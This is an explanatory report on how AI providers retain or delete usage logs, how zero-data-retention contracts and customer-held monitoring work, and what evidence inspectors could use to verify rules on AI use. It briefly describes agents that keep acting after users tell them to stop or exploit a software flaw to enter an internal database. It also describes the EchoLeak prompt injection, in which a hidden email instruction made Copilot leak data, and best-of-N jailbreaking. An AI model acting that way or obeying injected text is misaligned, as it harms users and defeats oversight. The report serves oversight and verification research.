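# Data retention limits, privacy law and the records available for verifying how AI is used

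## What a usage log contains and what an inspector would need from it

A usage log is a record of the requests that people and programs send to an AI model and the answers they get back, with or without the text itself. Companies that run AI models keep these logs to bill customers, trace faults and catch misuse. They also delete much of this data, often within about 30 days, partly because privacy law and their own contracts limit what they may keep.

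That deletion becomes a problem once somebody wants to enforce a rule on how AI is used. If a regulator forbade certain uses of a powerful model, or several states agreed to forbid them, an inspector from a national regulator, a treaty organisation or another state would have to find out what people had done with the model. Much of the evidence would be in usage logs. Rules based on the amount of computation have so far concentrated on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the computing threshold in the EU AI Act does not cover inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests.

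The provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests. It may be the developer that trained the model or a cloud company that resells access to it. The customer is the organisation that sends the requests, often on behalf of its own end users.

### One request from start to finish

An employee of a software firm might ask the firm's in-house assistant to look for security holes in a piece of code. The firm built the assistant on a hosted model, which runs on a provider's machines, and the firm's software reaches it over the internet.

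The first traces appear on the employee's laptop. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the evidence that AI systems leave for criminal investigators, lists chat histories, caches, configuration files and the traces that any program leaves in an operating system.

The question then goes to the firm's own server, where software adds the system instructions, which set out the model's role and limits, and perhaps some files from the firm's archive. The firm can also label the request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. Bedrock customers can attach up to 16 labels of their own to each request, such as the name of a team.

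When the request arrives, the provider's system checks the customer's credentials and can log the account, the time, the network address and the requested model. A sample Bedrock record published by AWS contains the time to the second, the account number, the caller's identity, the region, a request number, the type of operation, the exact model version and the messages themselves. Automated classifiers may also score the request for signs of misuse. OpenAI, for instance, scans images and files for child sexual abuse material as they come in.

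Many current models then produce long intermediate reasoning before they answer, which the employee may never see. The model may also call tools, for example to run the code in an isolated environment or query a database of known flaws. Each call can leave a record of what the model sent, what the tool returned and any errors. If the tool belongs to another company, that company now has a copy of whatever the model sent, and OpenAI tells its customers that the other company's retention policy applies to that copy.

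Finally, the provider returns the answer with a count of the tokens used. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and providers generally charge by the token. Ansari describes the record that Anthropic returns with each answer, which separately counts input tokens, output tokens, tokens written to or read from a cache, and tokens the model used for reasoning. The provider uses the count for billing, and the answer passes back through the firm's server to the employee.

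None of these records covers what the employee did next. In a narrow field, a log's designers can try to include that information. *A global log for medical AI* (2025), for example, proposes recording every call to a medical model and, where feasible, linking the record to later clinical actions or patient outcomes. A general-purpose provider has no comparable way to learn what happened after a call.

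### Content, metadata and the reasons for storing them

Content means the text, images, files and tool calls in a request or an answer. Metadata means data about the request, such as the account, the time, the model, the token count and the network address. The distinction matters because the privacy options that providers sell mostly remove content and leave metadata in place.

Content and metadata can overlap. OpenAI treats classifier outputs as "metadata derived from that customer content", so a label such as "possible cyber attack" can count as metadata even though it discloses the subject of the conversation. A customer's own label for a project can reveal just as much. Content and metadata may also be stored in different countries. OpenAI lets eligible customers choose the region where it stores their content, but this choice does not cover account, usage and billing data, so an inspector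 with legal powers in one country might be able to obtain only part of a record.

Providers can also store the same message in two kinds of record for different reasons. The abuse-monitoring log helps the provider detect breaches of its usage rules, and the provider deletes it on a schedule. Application state makes product features work. For example, OpenAI keeps the contents of its conversation-storage feature until someone deletes them, so that users can return to old conversations. This difference matters to an inspector because a suspect may be able to delete a saved conversation but cannot delete the abuse-monitoring log. A customer who uses only features that save nothing also leaves little application state to find.

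### Who holds what

Each party can store only the data it handles. The following table lists what each could keep, whether or not it does. The developer's column assumes that the request reaches the developer's own servers, which may not happen when a cloud company resells the model.

| Item | Developer | Cloud reseller | Customer | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own conversations |
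| System instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually as their author | Rarely |
| Full reasoning text | Yes | If it runs the model | Depends on the developer | Only what the product displays |
| Tool calls and results | Those that pass through the model | Those that pass through the model | Yes, for its own tools | Only what the product displays |
| Account, time and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
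| Token counts and bills | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Classifier scores | Its own | Its own | Its own, if it runs any | No |
| Name of the end user | Only for direct users | Only for direct users | Usually | Yes |

According to Ansari, OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning text, so only OpenAI holds the full version.

Resellers add their own monitoring, so a customer who has read only the developer's policy can be wrong about which records exist. Ansari reports that Google's cloud service runs a separate classifier on images that customers send to Anthropic's models and, for certain powerful models, logs prompts and answers regardless of the developer's own practice. At AWS, the customer has to turn on the detailed request log, which AWS then delivers to storage in the customer's own account. If the customer is under inspection, the fullest record may therefore be held by the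 party with the most reason to delete it.

Staeves and colleagues note that AI products may track their users' behaviour and that third parties often collect or buy this data, so investigators may still obtain it after one holder has deleted its copy.

### What rules on use might require an inspector to check

Two 2025 reports describe rules that states might want to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the RAND research institute, lists several that apply to deployed models. States might require companies to filter certain requests, keep a model out of wide deployment while its risks remain unmanageable, or restrict models specialised for military purposes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives examples closer to the level of individual requests. These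 include a ban on topics such as chemical or biological weapons, a cap on the computation that any one actor may spend on answers, and permission for approved users to ask sensitive questions that others may not. A state may also want evidence that a rival's civilian computing is used for civilian work, which *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares to the supervision of civilian nuclear technology.

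Harack and colleagues think that use is generally harder to regulate than development, for four reasons:

- People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many ends.
- The evidence is more private, or more sensitive for national security, than the evidence about how a developer trained a model.
- A small amount of use might be enough to help someone make a biological or cyber weapon, so an inspector would have to look closely at a large share of all use.
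- Most existing methods for proving that a model really produced a given answer run many times slower than the model does.

Baker and colleagues largely set aside small-scale use. Their methods are for activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips over several months, though they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous at a smaller scale. This is a serious gap for anyone worried about a single weapons project. They also observe that an inspector who tested only public AI products would miss non-public uses, such as a large disinformation operation.

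Some of the checks that Baker and colleagues consider require the company to store its users' prompts, which might include medical data or classified intelligence. They acknowledge that even storing them could leak secrets and conflict with data protection rules or customers' wishes. They roughly calculate that storage would be cheap, adding on the order of 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running the model.

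### Four questions for the log

The evidence that someone used a model for a forbidden purpose is mostly in the content, which includes the prompt, the system instructions, the tool calls and the answer. Account names and token counts may raise a suspicion but cannot settle it, and a classifier score covers only categories chosen in advance. Even complete content can be insufficient. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that finds software vulnerabilities, where a legitimate security tester and a criminal might send exactly the same request. To tell them apart, an inspector might need to see a contract for security testing that no AI company has ever held.

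The inspector also needs to know that the model named in the log produced the answer. In an ordinary log entry, the provider's own system fills in the model name. The minimal "inference transcript" that Harack and colleagues describe would contain the input and output tokens, the metadata, and a fingerprint of the model, which is an identifier that ties the record to one particular model.

Showing that nobody broke a rule is harder than showing that somebody did. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses comply and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Even a detailed usage log helps mainly with declared uses. An inspector who found nothing forbidden in the log would still need some other way to show that it was complete.

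Metadata can show who used the model, but often only at the level of the customer. A provider can usually tell which account sent a request. Ansari distinguishes this from the full identity checks that financial regulation requires, and notes that Anthropic collects identity documents only in defined circumstances. In the AWS sample record, the caller appears as a role within the customer's account, and many programs or members of staff may share one role. To identify the person behind a request, the inspector would need the customer's own sign-in records. The caller may also be an automated agent. Staeves and colleagues argue that investigators must then establish what caused the agent to act, because they cannot otherwise attribute a malicious action to a person.

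How much someone used a model is the easiest thing to establish, because an inspector can work it out from token counts and bills without seeing any content. Ansari found token accounting for each request in production at all four companies surveyed, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. With account records as well, an inspector could test a cap on any one actor's use, unless the actor had spread the work over many accounts or several resellers. Region records show where the provider admitted and routed a request, but they do not prove which hardware ran it. All these figures come from the provider, so the inspector has to trust the provider or find an independent check. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms in the survey, including token accounting and account tracing, as inadequate against a state that runs models on its own infrastructure.

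Explaining an incident takes the most evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator would want after an agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, causes harm. The items include the system and user prompts, any outside material the model read, its reasoning and actions, logs from the surrounding software, and timestamps and identifiers to put everything in order. To reconstruct the event, the investigator would also need the exact model version and settings such as the random seed, which controls the randomness in the model's answers.

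Ezell and colleagues apply the list to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to disclose confidential data. The public advisories describe the flaw but omit the details needed to explain how and why the assistant complied. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences. Metadata would have helped to date the event and identify the accounts, but would have done little to explain the assistant's behaviour.

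Even in a full log, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and a series of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible where the provider has agreed not to store any content.

The evidence for any of these inquiries could be unavailable to an inspector for four reasons. Providers delete much of the content they log after a set period. Some customers have contracts that bar providers from storing their content. Some services encrypt conversations so that the company holding them cannot read them. Some people run models on their own machines, where no provider sees the request.

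## How long AI providers keep logs, and what zero-data-retention contracts remove

Thirty days is the most common retention period in the policies of the large AI providers. But the text of a conversation may be kept for years or not kept at all, depending on the product, the model and the customer's contract.

### Consumer services

A chatbot's own app or website usually saves users' conversations, which count as application state. The retention periods in the table below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The table leaves out Microsoft's and Amazon's consumer assistants.

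| Service | Default | Other periods | Policy as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | July 2026 |
| Gemini apps | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Temporary chats, or chats with activity saving off: 72 hours. Chats read by human reviewers: up to 3 years | May 2026 |

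These defaults help an inspector, because someone who uses ChatGPT or Claude and never deletes anything leaves a record with no set deletion date. But someone with something to hide could use temporary Gemini chats, which normally stay with the account for three days, or delete each ChatGPT conversation and wait a month. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete files that the user saved separately.

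The copies that users cannot delete are harder to trace to a person. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic de-identifies the chats it keeps for training. An inspector could use these copies to learn what people ask models to do, but would often struggle to prove who asked.

### Business services

Businesses mostly use models through an API, which lets their own software send requests, or through workplace versions of the chatbots. The next table draws on OpenAI's guide to API data and its description of its workplace plans; Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*; Google's policy for its cloud platform and its *Abuse monitoring* for the separate Gemini developer API; Microsoft's policy for its Foundry platform; and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in its European Sovereign Cloud edition.

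| Service | How long the provider keeps content on standard terms | Policy as of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring log | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, or a limit of 90 days or more set by the customer | Undated |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Claude for Work and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | June 2026 |
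| Google Cloud, most Google models | Flagged prompts only, up to 90 days | November 2026 |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Gemini developer API | All prompts and answers, 55 days | February 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of suspicious traffic, with no period stated | May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI models other than the open-weight ones | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | Undated (2026) |
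| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Undated (2026) |

What Google logs, and for how long, depends on which of its two services receives the request. The developer API keeps every prompt and answer for 55 days. On Google Cloud, the 90-day log for most Gemini models contains only prompts that a classifier has flagged. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, which large companies tend to negotiate, are exempt from this logging by default. Most requests to Gemini on Google Cloud therefore probably leave no text in an abuse-monitoring log, even if the customer never asked for ZDR.

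Microsoft's policy for Azure OpenAI no longer specifies how many days the company keeps prompts and answers. Simon (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's question forum, pointed out that a version from September 2024 had described storing all of them for up to 30 days. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee who moderates the forum, replied that the 30 days still applied, but a forum reply from 2025 is weak evidence of what Microsoft does in late 2026. Microsoft also seems to store less than it did. The current policy describes automated checks that store nothing, and says that if these checks suggest abuse, some prompts and answers are stored for human review.

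Anthropic's documents are also hard to reconcile. Its developer guide from November 2026, *API and data retention*, says prompts and answers are "not retained by default" except for its most capable models, which require 30-day retention. Yet the same guide calls 30-day retention "standard", and the June policy says Anthropic deletes API content within 30 days. An inspector could not tell from these documents whether Anthropic would keep the text of an ordinary request to an older model for a month or not at all.

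Some of Anthropic's workplace records last much longer. Its Compliance API lets business customers retrieve records of their staff's activity, and the API's activity feed goes back six years. Transcripts of sessions that staff run on their own machines, such as those in the programming assistant Claude Code, also remain available for six years unless the customer sets another period. These transcripts could be very useful after an incident involving a coding agent, but the Compliance API does not capture local sessions covered by zero data retention.

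### What changes when a customer gets ZDR

Customers must apply to OpenAI for ZDR or for a weaker arrangement called Modified Abuse Monitoring. OpenAI approves applicants individually and refers questions about eligibility to its sales team. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of them.

The customer then picks a setting for its whole organisation or for individual projects, and can leave some projects on ordinary terms. A company could therefore have a month of logs for its public chatbot and none for its research team, so an inspector would need to ask about each project.

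Modified Abuse Monitoring only keeps the text of requests and answers out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log, so features that save data continue to save it. For example, the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for text, by default stores each answer as application state for at least 30 days, even for customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring. Zero data retention (ZDR) prevents this copy too, because OpenAI doesn't store the answer even when the customer's software asks it to.

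ZDR covers only some endpoints, the separate addresses for different types of request. OpenAI lists 28 endpoints, of which 13 qualify, including the main ones for text, images, speech and live conversation. File storage, batch jobs, fine-tuning and hosted agents do not qualify. A customer with ZDR can still use them, but OpenAI generally stores that data until the customer deletes it.

Anthropic runs a similar scheme. It covers the main interface for sending messages to Claude, but not the consumer apps, the ordinary workplace chat interface or the hosted agents. Anthropic approves each organisation separately, even when one customer owns several. Claude Code on enterprise plans has a separate zero-data-retention arrangement, which Anthropic says does not cover developers who sign in with personal accounts. These developers can therefore create records that their employer believes do not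 exist.

The following table shows what remains on the provider's side, apart from the exceptions for flagged content and legal duties.

| Data | OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI, ZDR | Anthropic, ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary requests | None in the abuse-monitoring log, but the Responses API stores answers by default | None | None |
| Saved conversations | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | In memory for up to 1 hour after last use; hosted-agent sessions until the customer deletes them |
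| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Batch jobs | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours | In memory until the cache expires |
| Classifier results | Apparently kept | Apparently kept | Kept |

A prompt cache stores numbers the model has computed from a prompt, so that the model does not have to process the same text again. The cache disappears too quickly to help most inspections. Saved files and batch jobs are more likely to help, if the customer has not deleted them.

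At Google Cloud, customers have to take several steps to get ZDR. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, the customer must be exempt from abuse logging, leave the optional request log off, and turn off conversation storage in one of the interfaces, where it is on by default. The customer must also turn off a cache that lasts up to 24 hours and avoid certain features. One of these features bases answers on Google Maps and stores prompts and answers for 30 days, and nobody can disable that storage. If a customer misses a setting, an inspector may have a record that the customer did not intend to create.

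Google also uses the term ZDR more loosely. For a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Google describes this log as consistent with ZDR for customers with a Master Agreement, because it has no right to let its staff read the log. An inspector who hears that a customer has ZDR should therefore ask whether any text has been kept. Under its stricter equivalent setting, AWS does not write requests and answers to durable storage or share them with the model's developer.

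### The checks that continue under ZDR

Automated checks continue under ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company's safety systems still evaluate each interaction. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and enforcement apply to all traffic, even where the company temporarily allows ZDR for its most capable models. Microsoft may also continue automated review for customers who have its version of modified monitoring. If the review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask them to accept human review.

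These checks are a poor substitute for a log. OpenAI concedes that some harmful plans become visible only across several interactions, so a system that examines each interaction separately can miss them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with monitoring systems that can use logs held by the customer.

Classifier results are also of little use for checking a new rule against past traffic. Suppose states agreed next year to forbid a use that no classifier currently detects. An inspector could search the previous month's traffic for that use if the provider had stored the text, but not if it had kept only classifier results.

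Microsoft customers can check that storage is off in their account settings, where an approved account has an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". An inspector could ask to see this entry before requesting logs, although it is still Microsoft's own statement about its system.

### When providers keep content anyway

Every arrangement has exceptions, and the most important one for an inspector concerns flagged content. Under both its consumer and business policies, if Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. The two-year limit also applies to customers with ZDR. Anthropic keeps classifier results for those customers too, but does not say for how long.

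Anthropic might therefore hold a score for as long as five years without the text of the conversation it was based on. The score would show that software once judged the conversation suspicious, but nobody could use it to check whether the software was right. The longer retention period does not apply to misuse that the classifiers missed.

OpenAI's API policy sets no comparable limit for flagged text. On standard terms, OpenAI may keep abuse-monitoring logs beyond 30 days when the law requires it, or when it considers longer storage reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. This lets OpenAI preserve evidence of a serious case, but outsiders cannot predict how long it will keep that evidence.

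Even under a zero-data-retention contract, OpenAI keeps images that its scan flags as suspected child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires providers to report apparent cases. This exception does not cover the text of the conversation.

When a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or reports a fault, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. People planning a crime are unlikely to submit feedback, so these records probably cover few such cases. The providers also reserve the right to keep data when the law requires it, which in practice can mean a court order.

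### Safety Retention

OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a specific customer for particular models, under a clause it calls Safety Retention, if this is "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. OpenAI may then store, and let its staff read, any content from the customer's use of those models that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules. Other content stays under the old terms.

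This clause is the closest thing in these contracts to an investigative power. A regulator that suspected a customer could ask OpenAI to start keeping evidence, without demanding logs from everyone else. But OpenAI decides whether to use the clause, and its guide gives no definition of "severe risk activity" and no retention period for the content.

The advance notice is a bigger weakness, because a customer who is the suspect can stop, or move the work to another provider or to a model on its own machines. The clause probably works better when the suspect is one of the customer's users, who may never hear of the notice.

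Safety Retention cannot recover text from before the change, because OpenAI never stored it. Anthropic likewise says that when a zero-data-retention customer turns on 30-day retention for one part of its account, the setting applies only to requests sent afterwards.

### Data residency outside the United States

Some governments and companies want data to stay in their own country or region, and providers sell this as data residency. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) announced the option for eligible API customers and workplace customers in many markets.

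OpenAI offers API customers ten storage regions, and the choice affects what evidence is available. A customer who chooses the United States can keep the ordinary 30-day abuse-monitoring log. A customer who chooses any other region must first get approval for reduced logging and sign an amendment on retention. In eight of these nine regions, including the United Kingdom, Japan and India, this means ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. In Europe, OpenAI also accepts Safety Retention, or an encrypted log that its staff may read only if the law requires it.

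Suppose a bank in Seoul stores its data in South Korea under these terms, and a Korean regulator later wants to know how the bank used the model. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log contains none of the bank's text, but it does include any suspicious images. The Korean storage holds any files, batch jobs and other saved data that the bank has not deleted. Account, usage and billing data may be in another country. The model also runs outside South Korea, because OpenAI processes requests locally only in the United States, Europe and, for some models, the United Arab Emirates.

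The regulator's best source would then be the bank, the party under investigation. If the bank had accepted OpenAI's ordinary global terms, OpenAI would have kept the bank's text for up to 30 days, though not necessarily in Korea. The regulator could have requested that text, but might have needed a foreign authority's help to get it.

OpenAI doesn't explain the rule in its guide. One possible reason is that its staff would otherwise have to read locally stored text from abroad. Other providers combine local storage with monitoring. Microsoft keeps its abuse-monitoring data in the customer's region and, for models deployed in the European Economic Area, uses reviewers located there. Google stores flagged prompts in the region the customer selected. A regulator outside the United States could reasonably ask OpenAI to do the same.

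### How much traffic ZDR covers

How much ZDR matters for verification depends on how much traffic runs under it. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about ZDR does not give the share of its customers or traffic covered, and neither do Anthropic's or Google's retention policies. Unless a provider has published a figure elsewhere, outsiders do not know how much traffic ZDR covers.

The contract terms only roughly indicate how much use ZDR covers. ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*), so the gap in records is mainly in business use. Customers need approval for ZDR, which should limit their number. But OpenAI says that requiring organisations to let the provider keep sensitive content would, for many of them, conflict with their security obligations or promises to clients. OpenAI was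 promoting a product when it wrote this, but banks and hospitals clearly do have such obligations.

Even a count of customers could be misleading. OpenAI reported more than a million business customers in November 2025, but a few very large ones could account for much of the traffic. One contract can also cover many people, because Anthropic allows certain products built on Claude to extend ZDR to their own business customers, who may have no direct contract with Anthropic.

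The most useful figure would be the share of tokens that each provider processes under ZDR, broken down by model and region. A regulator could ask for it now, because providers know which projects have ZDR and could calculate the share from their billing records.

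## Logs held by the customer and read only by automated monitors

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider can check each request as it arrives but cannot look back at the text of earlier ones. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided this safeguard was too weak for their most capable models. Each now offers a design in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software reads it there. An inspector could therefore find records that would not exist under ZDR, but the organisation holding them might be the one under investigation.

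### What single-request checks miss

The first example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a filter has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each variation, independently of the others. An attacker who sends 300 variations then has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A check that handles each request separately cannot detect that the requests are part of a series.

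This example is a weaker argument for storing text than it seems, because Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with ZDR. It could therefore notice an account with 299 blocked requests in one afternoon without storing their text. Stored text matters more when no single request looks suspicious. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example OpenAI gave Axios, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might reasonably ask either question.

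An attacker can also divide the work between accounts. Anthropic says its classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns only by analysing many requests together. Requests made with stolen credentials come from a valid account, so a monitor can detect a change only by comparing them with the account's normal activity. OpenAI gives the example of an AI agent that continues after its user has told it to stop, which a monitor can detect only if it has access to both the instruction and the later actions.

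According to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, told reporters in August that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information between requests. In his view, the companies disagreed about how much of the original text they needed in addition to the alerts.

### The 30-day rule and the reaction to it

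On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for what it calls Covered Models. These are models whose abilities, for example in cybersecurity or software engineering, greatly exceed those of earlier models and make misuse riskier. The first were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

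The rule required organisations with ZDR to turn on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use a Covered Model, though they could keep ZDR for older models. An inspector who visited such an organisation in July might have found a month of text from its use of Fable 5 and nothing from its use of earlier versions of Claude. The rule made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

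Anthropic did not always hold the text. AWS kept it for customers who reached the model through Amazon Bedrock, and Google kept it for customers of its cloud service. The inspector would have had to approach whichever company stored the log.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flagged something. Anthropic says that a tamper-proof log records every such access and that reviewers cannot suppress or change the entries. This log would also be useful evidence, because an inspector could learn from it whether and when Anthropic had looked into a suspicious conversation.

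Many businesses responded by not using Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* (2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests of the model because Anthropic would have received the foundation's private questions. Anthropic had predicted in an August risk report that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule, and that the company could lose business if competitors did not do the same.

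Customers also had contractual and regulatory reasons to object. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that a business which adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify its own customers and amend contracts. Many regulated companies also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not be among the people allowed.

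On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing instead of adopting Anthropic's data-logging rule. The system is designed to look for misuse across several interactions while still allowing OpenAI to offer zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it directly with Anthropic's policy. A day later, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was about to soften the rule.

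Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, alongside the release of Fable 5.1. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described this as a retreat after customers pushed back. The headline overstates the change, since 30 days of retention remains the default for every Covered Model. Anthropic says it worked on the design with more than 100 customers, so it had probably started well before OpenAI's preview. Even so, Anthropic had imposed its rule alone, and it offered large customers a way out after only twelve weeks. A regulator should not rely on providers to keep evidence voluntarily while their competitors can win business by keeping less.

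Anthropic also brought ZDR back temporarily, letting eligible customers use the Fable models under it for their own internal business applications until the new system is ready. Anthropic may withdraw this permission, including in response to misuse. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reached public beta only in late November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). An inspector investigating what a large bank did with Fable 5.1 in October may therefore find fewer records than one investigating its use of Fable 5 in July.

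### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Suppose a bank employee sends a request to Fable 5.2. Automated safeguards screen the individual request, as they do under ordinary ZDR. The prompt and answer then go to storage in the bank's own cloud account. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete. The beta works with Amazon's and Google's storage services, and support for Microsoft's AI platform is due to follow. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the bank pays its cloud company to store, read and move the data.

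The bank can encrypt the text with its own keys, decide who has access and log each time somebody opens a file. The monitoring software cannot search text that it cannot decrypt, so the bank has to let it use the keys.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offers customer storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options, and each customer turns on the ones it needs. A customer that chose only the keys would presumably leave the log with Anthropic, and one that did not choose fully automated review might still allow Anthropic's reviewers to read flagged text. An inspector should therefore ask which options a company selected.

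Accounts of the retention period differ. DeepLearning.AI reported that the 30-day requirement would stay and only the location of the data would change. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic's announcement mentions only "a rolling window of traffic". These accounts could all be true if 30 days is the minimum and customers may keep the data for longer. The minimum matters most to an inspector, because a customer with something to hide is unlikely to keep data longer than required.

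The monitor searches this window for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. It can also detect agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to enter an internal database.

When the monitor finds a possible threat, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The alert contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can collect it from the bank's storage or through an API and feed it into the software that gathers their other security warnings. The team then opens the underlying conversations and decides whether the alert was right. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot read the conversations.

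When a customer uses Claude through Bedrock or a Google-managed service, AWS or Google runs the monitoring and all the data stays within that company's environment. Anthropic, which built the model, may then have little data to give an inspector.

Anthropic says that the flags "go directly to the customer", but it does not say in its announcement whether it also receives a copy. If Anthropic receives no copy, a customer that is breaking the rules could be the only party to get the warning. Anthropic would still get some information from screening individual requests, but the new monitor is supposed to improve on that screening.

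### Private Safety Processing and Private Retention

OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, and by November its data guide described the feature as a form of ZDR. The customer has to meet technical requirements, including setting up storage that it controls. The text of its requests and the answers it receives stays there, encrypted, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

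OpenAI also sends the customer an alert when it finds suspicious activity, but it keeps a short safety signal for itself. This signal gives the category and severity of the suspected activity, without any of the text. OpenAI uses it to decide whether to take action against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can investigate with its own records.

A customer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, and may choose to share some of the text in support. A customer acting in bad faith could share only the innocent parts of a conversation, and OpenAI would have no copy to check them against.

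An inspector could use the safety signals to decide which customers to visit. For example, a regulator could ask OpenAI which customers had triggered severe alerts about cyberattacks in the past month, and then visit only those.

In another version, called Private Retention (formerly Eyes Off), OpenAI stores the text itself. It may give a customer with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring advance written notice that a particular model no longer qualifies for those terms. OpenAI then keeps the customer's content in an encrypted abuse-monitoring log on infrastructure it manages, and its staff do not review the log unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, by contrast, staff may read flagged content.

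Private Retention is available only for the two main text endpoints and the Decisions API. OpenAI says it may retain "flagged content and a sample of requests" for the Decisions API, and that the same policy applies to the Responses API. The log may therefore be incomplete. An inspector could use it to examine conversations that OpenAI's software had flagged and, if the sample is random, to estimate how common a certain use was. But the inspector could not use it to establish that a customer had never used the model for a forbidden purpose.

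It is also unclear who could decrypt the log. In August OpenAI described storage on its own infrastructure, with keys that the customer would control and OpenAI's staff would not have. But the November guide allows human review when the law requires it, so either the customer would have to hand over its key or OpenAI would have some way to extract the text through its own systems. A separate OpenAI service lets customers encrypt data with keys they manage at AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, but its guide describes the service as covering application state, which does not settle who could decrypt the log.

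Who can decrypt the log would matter a great deal to an inspector with a court order. If OpenAI can decrypt it alone, Private Retention is much better for an investigation than a log held by the customer, because the suspect cannot control the log. If the customer controls the only key, the suspect can make the log unreadable by destroying that key.

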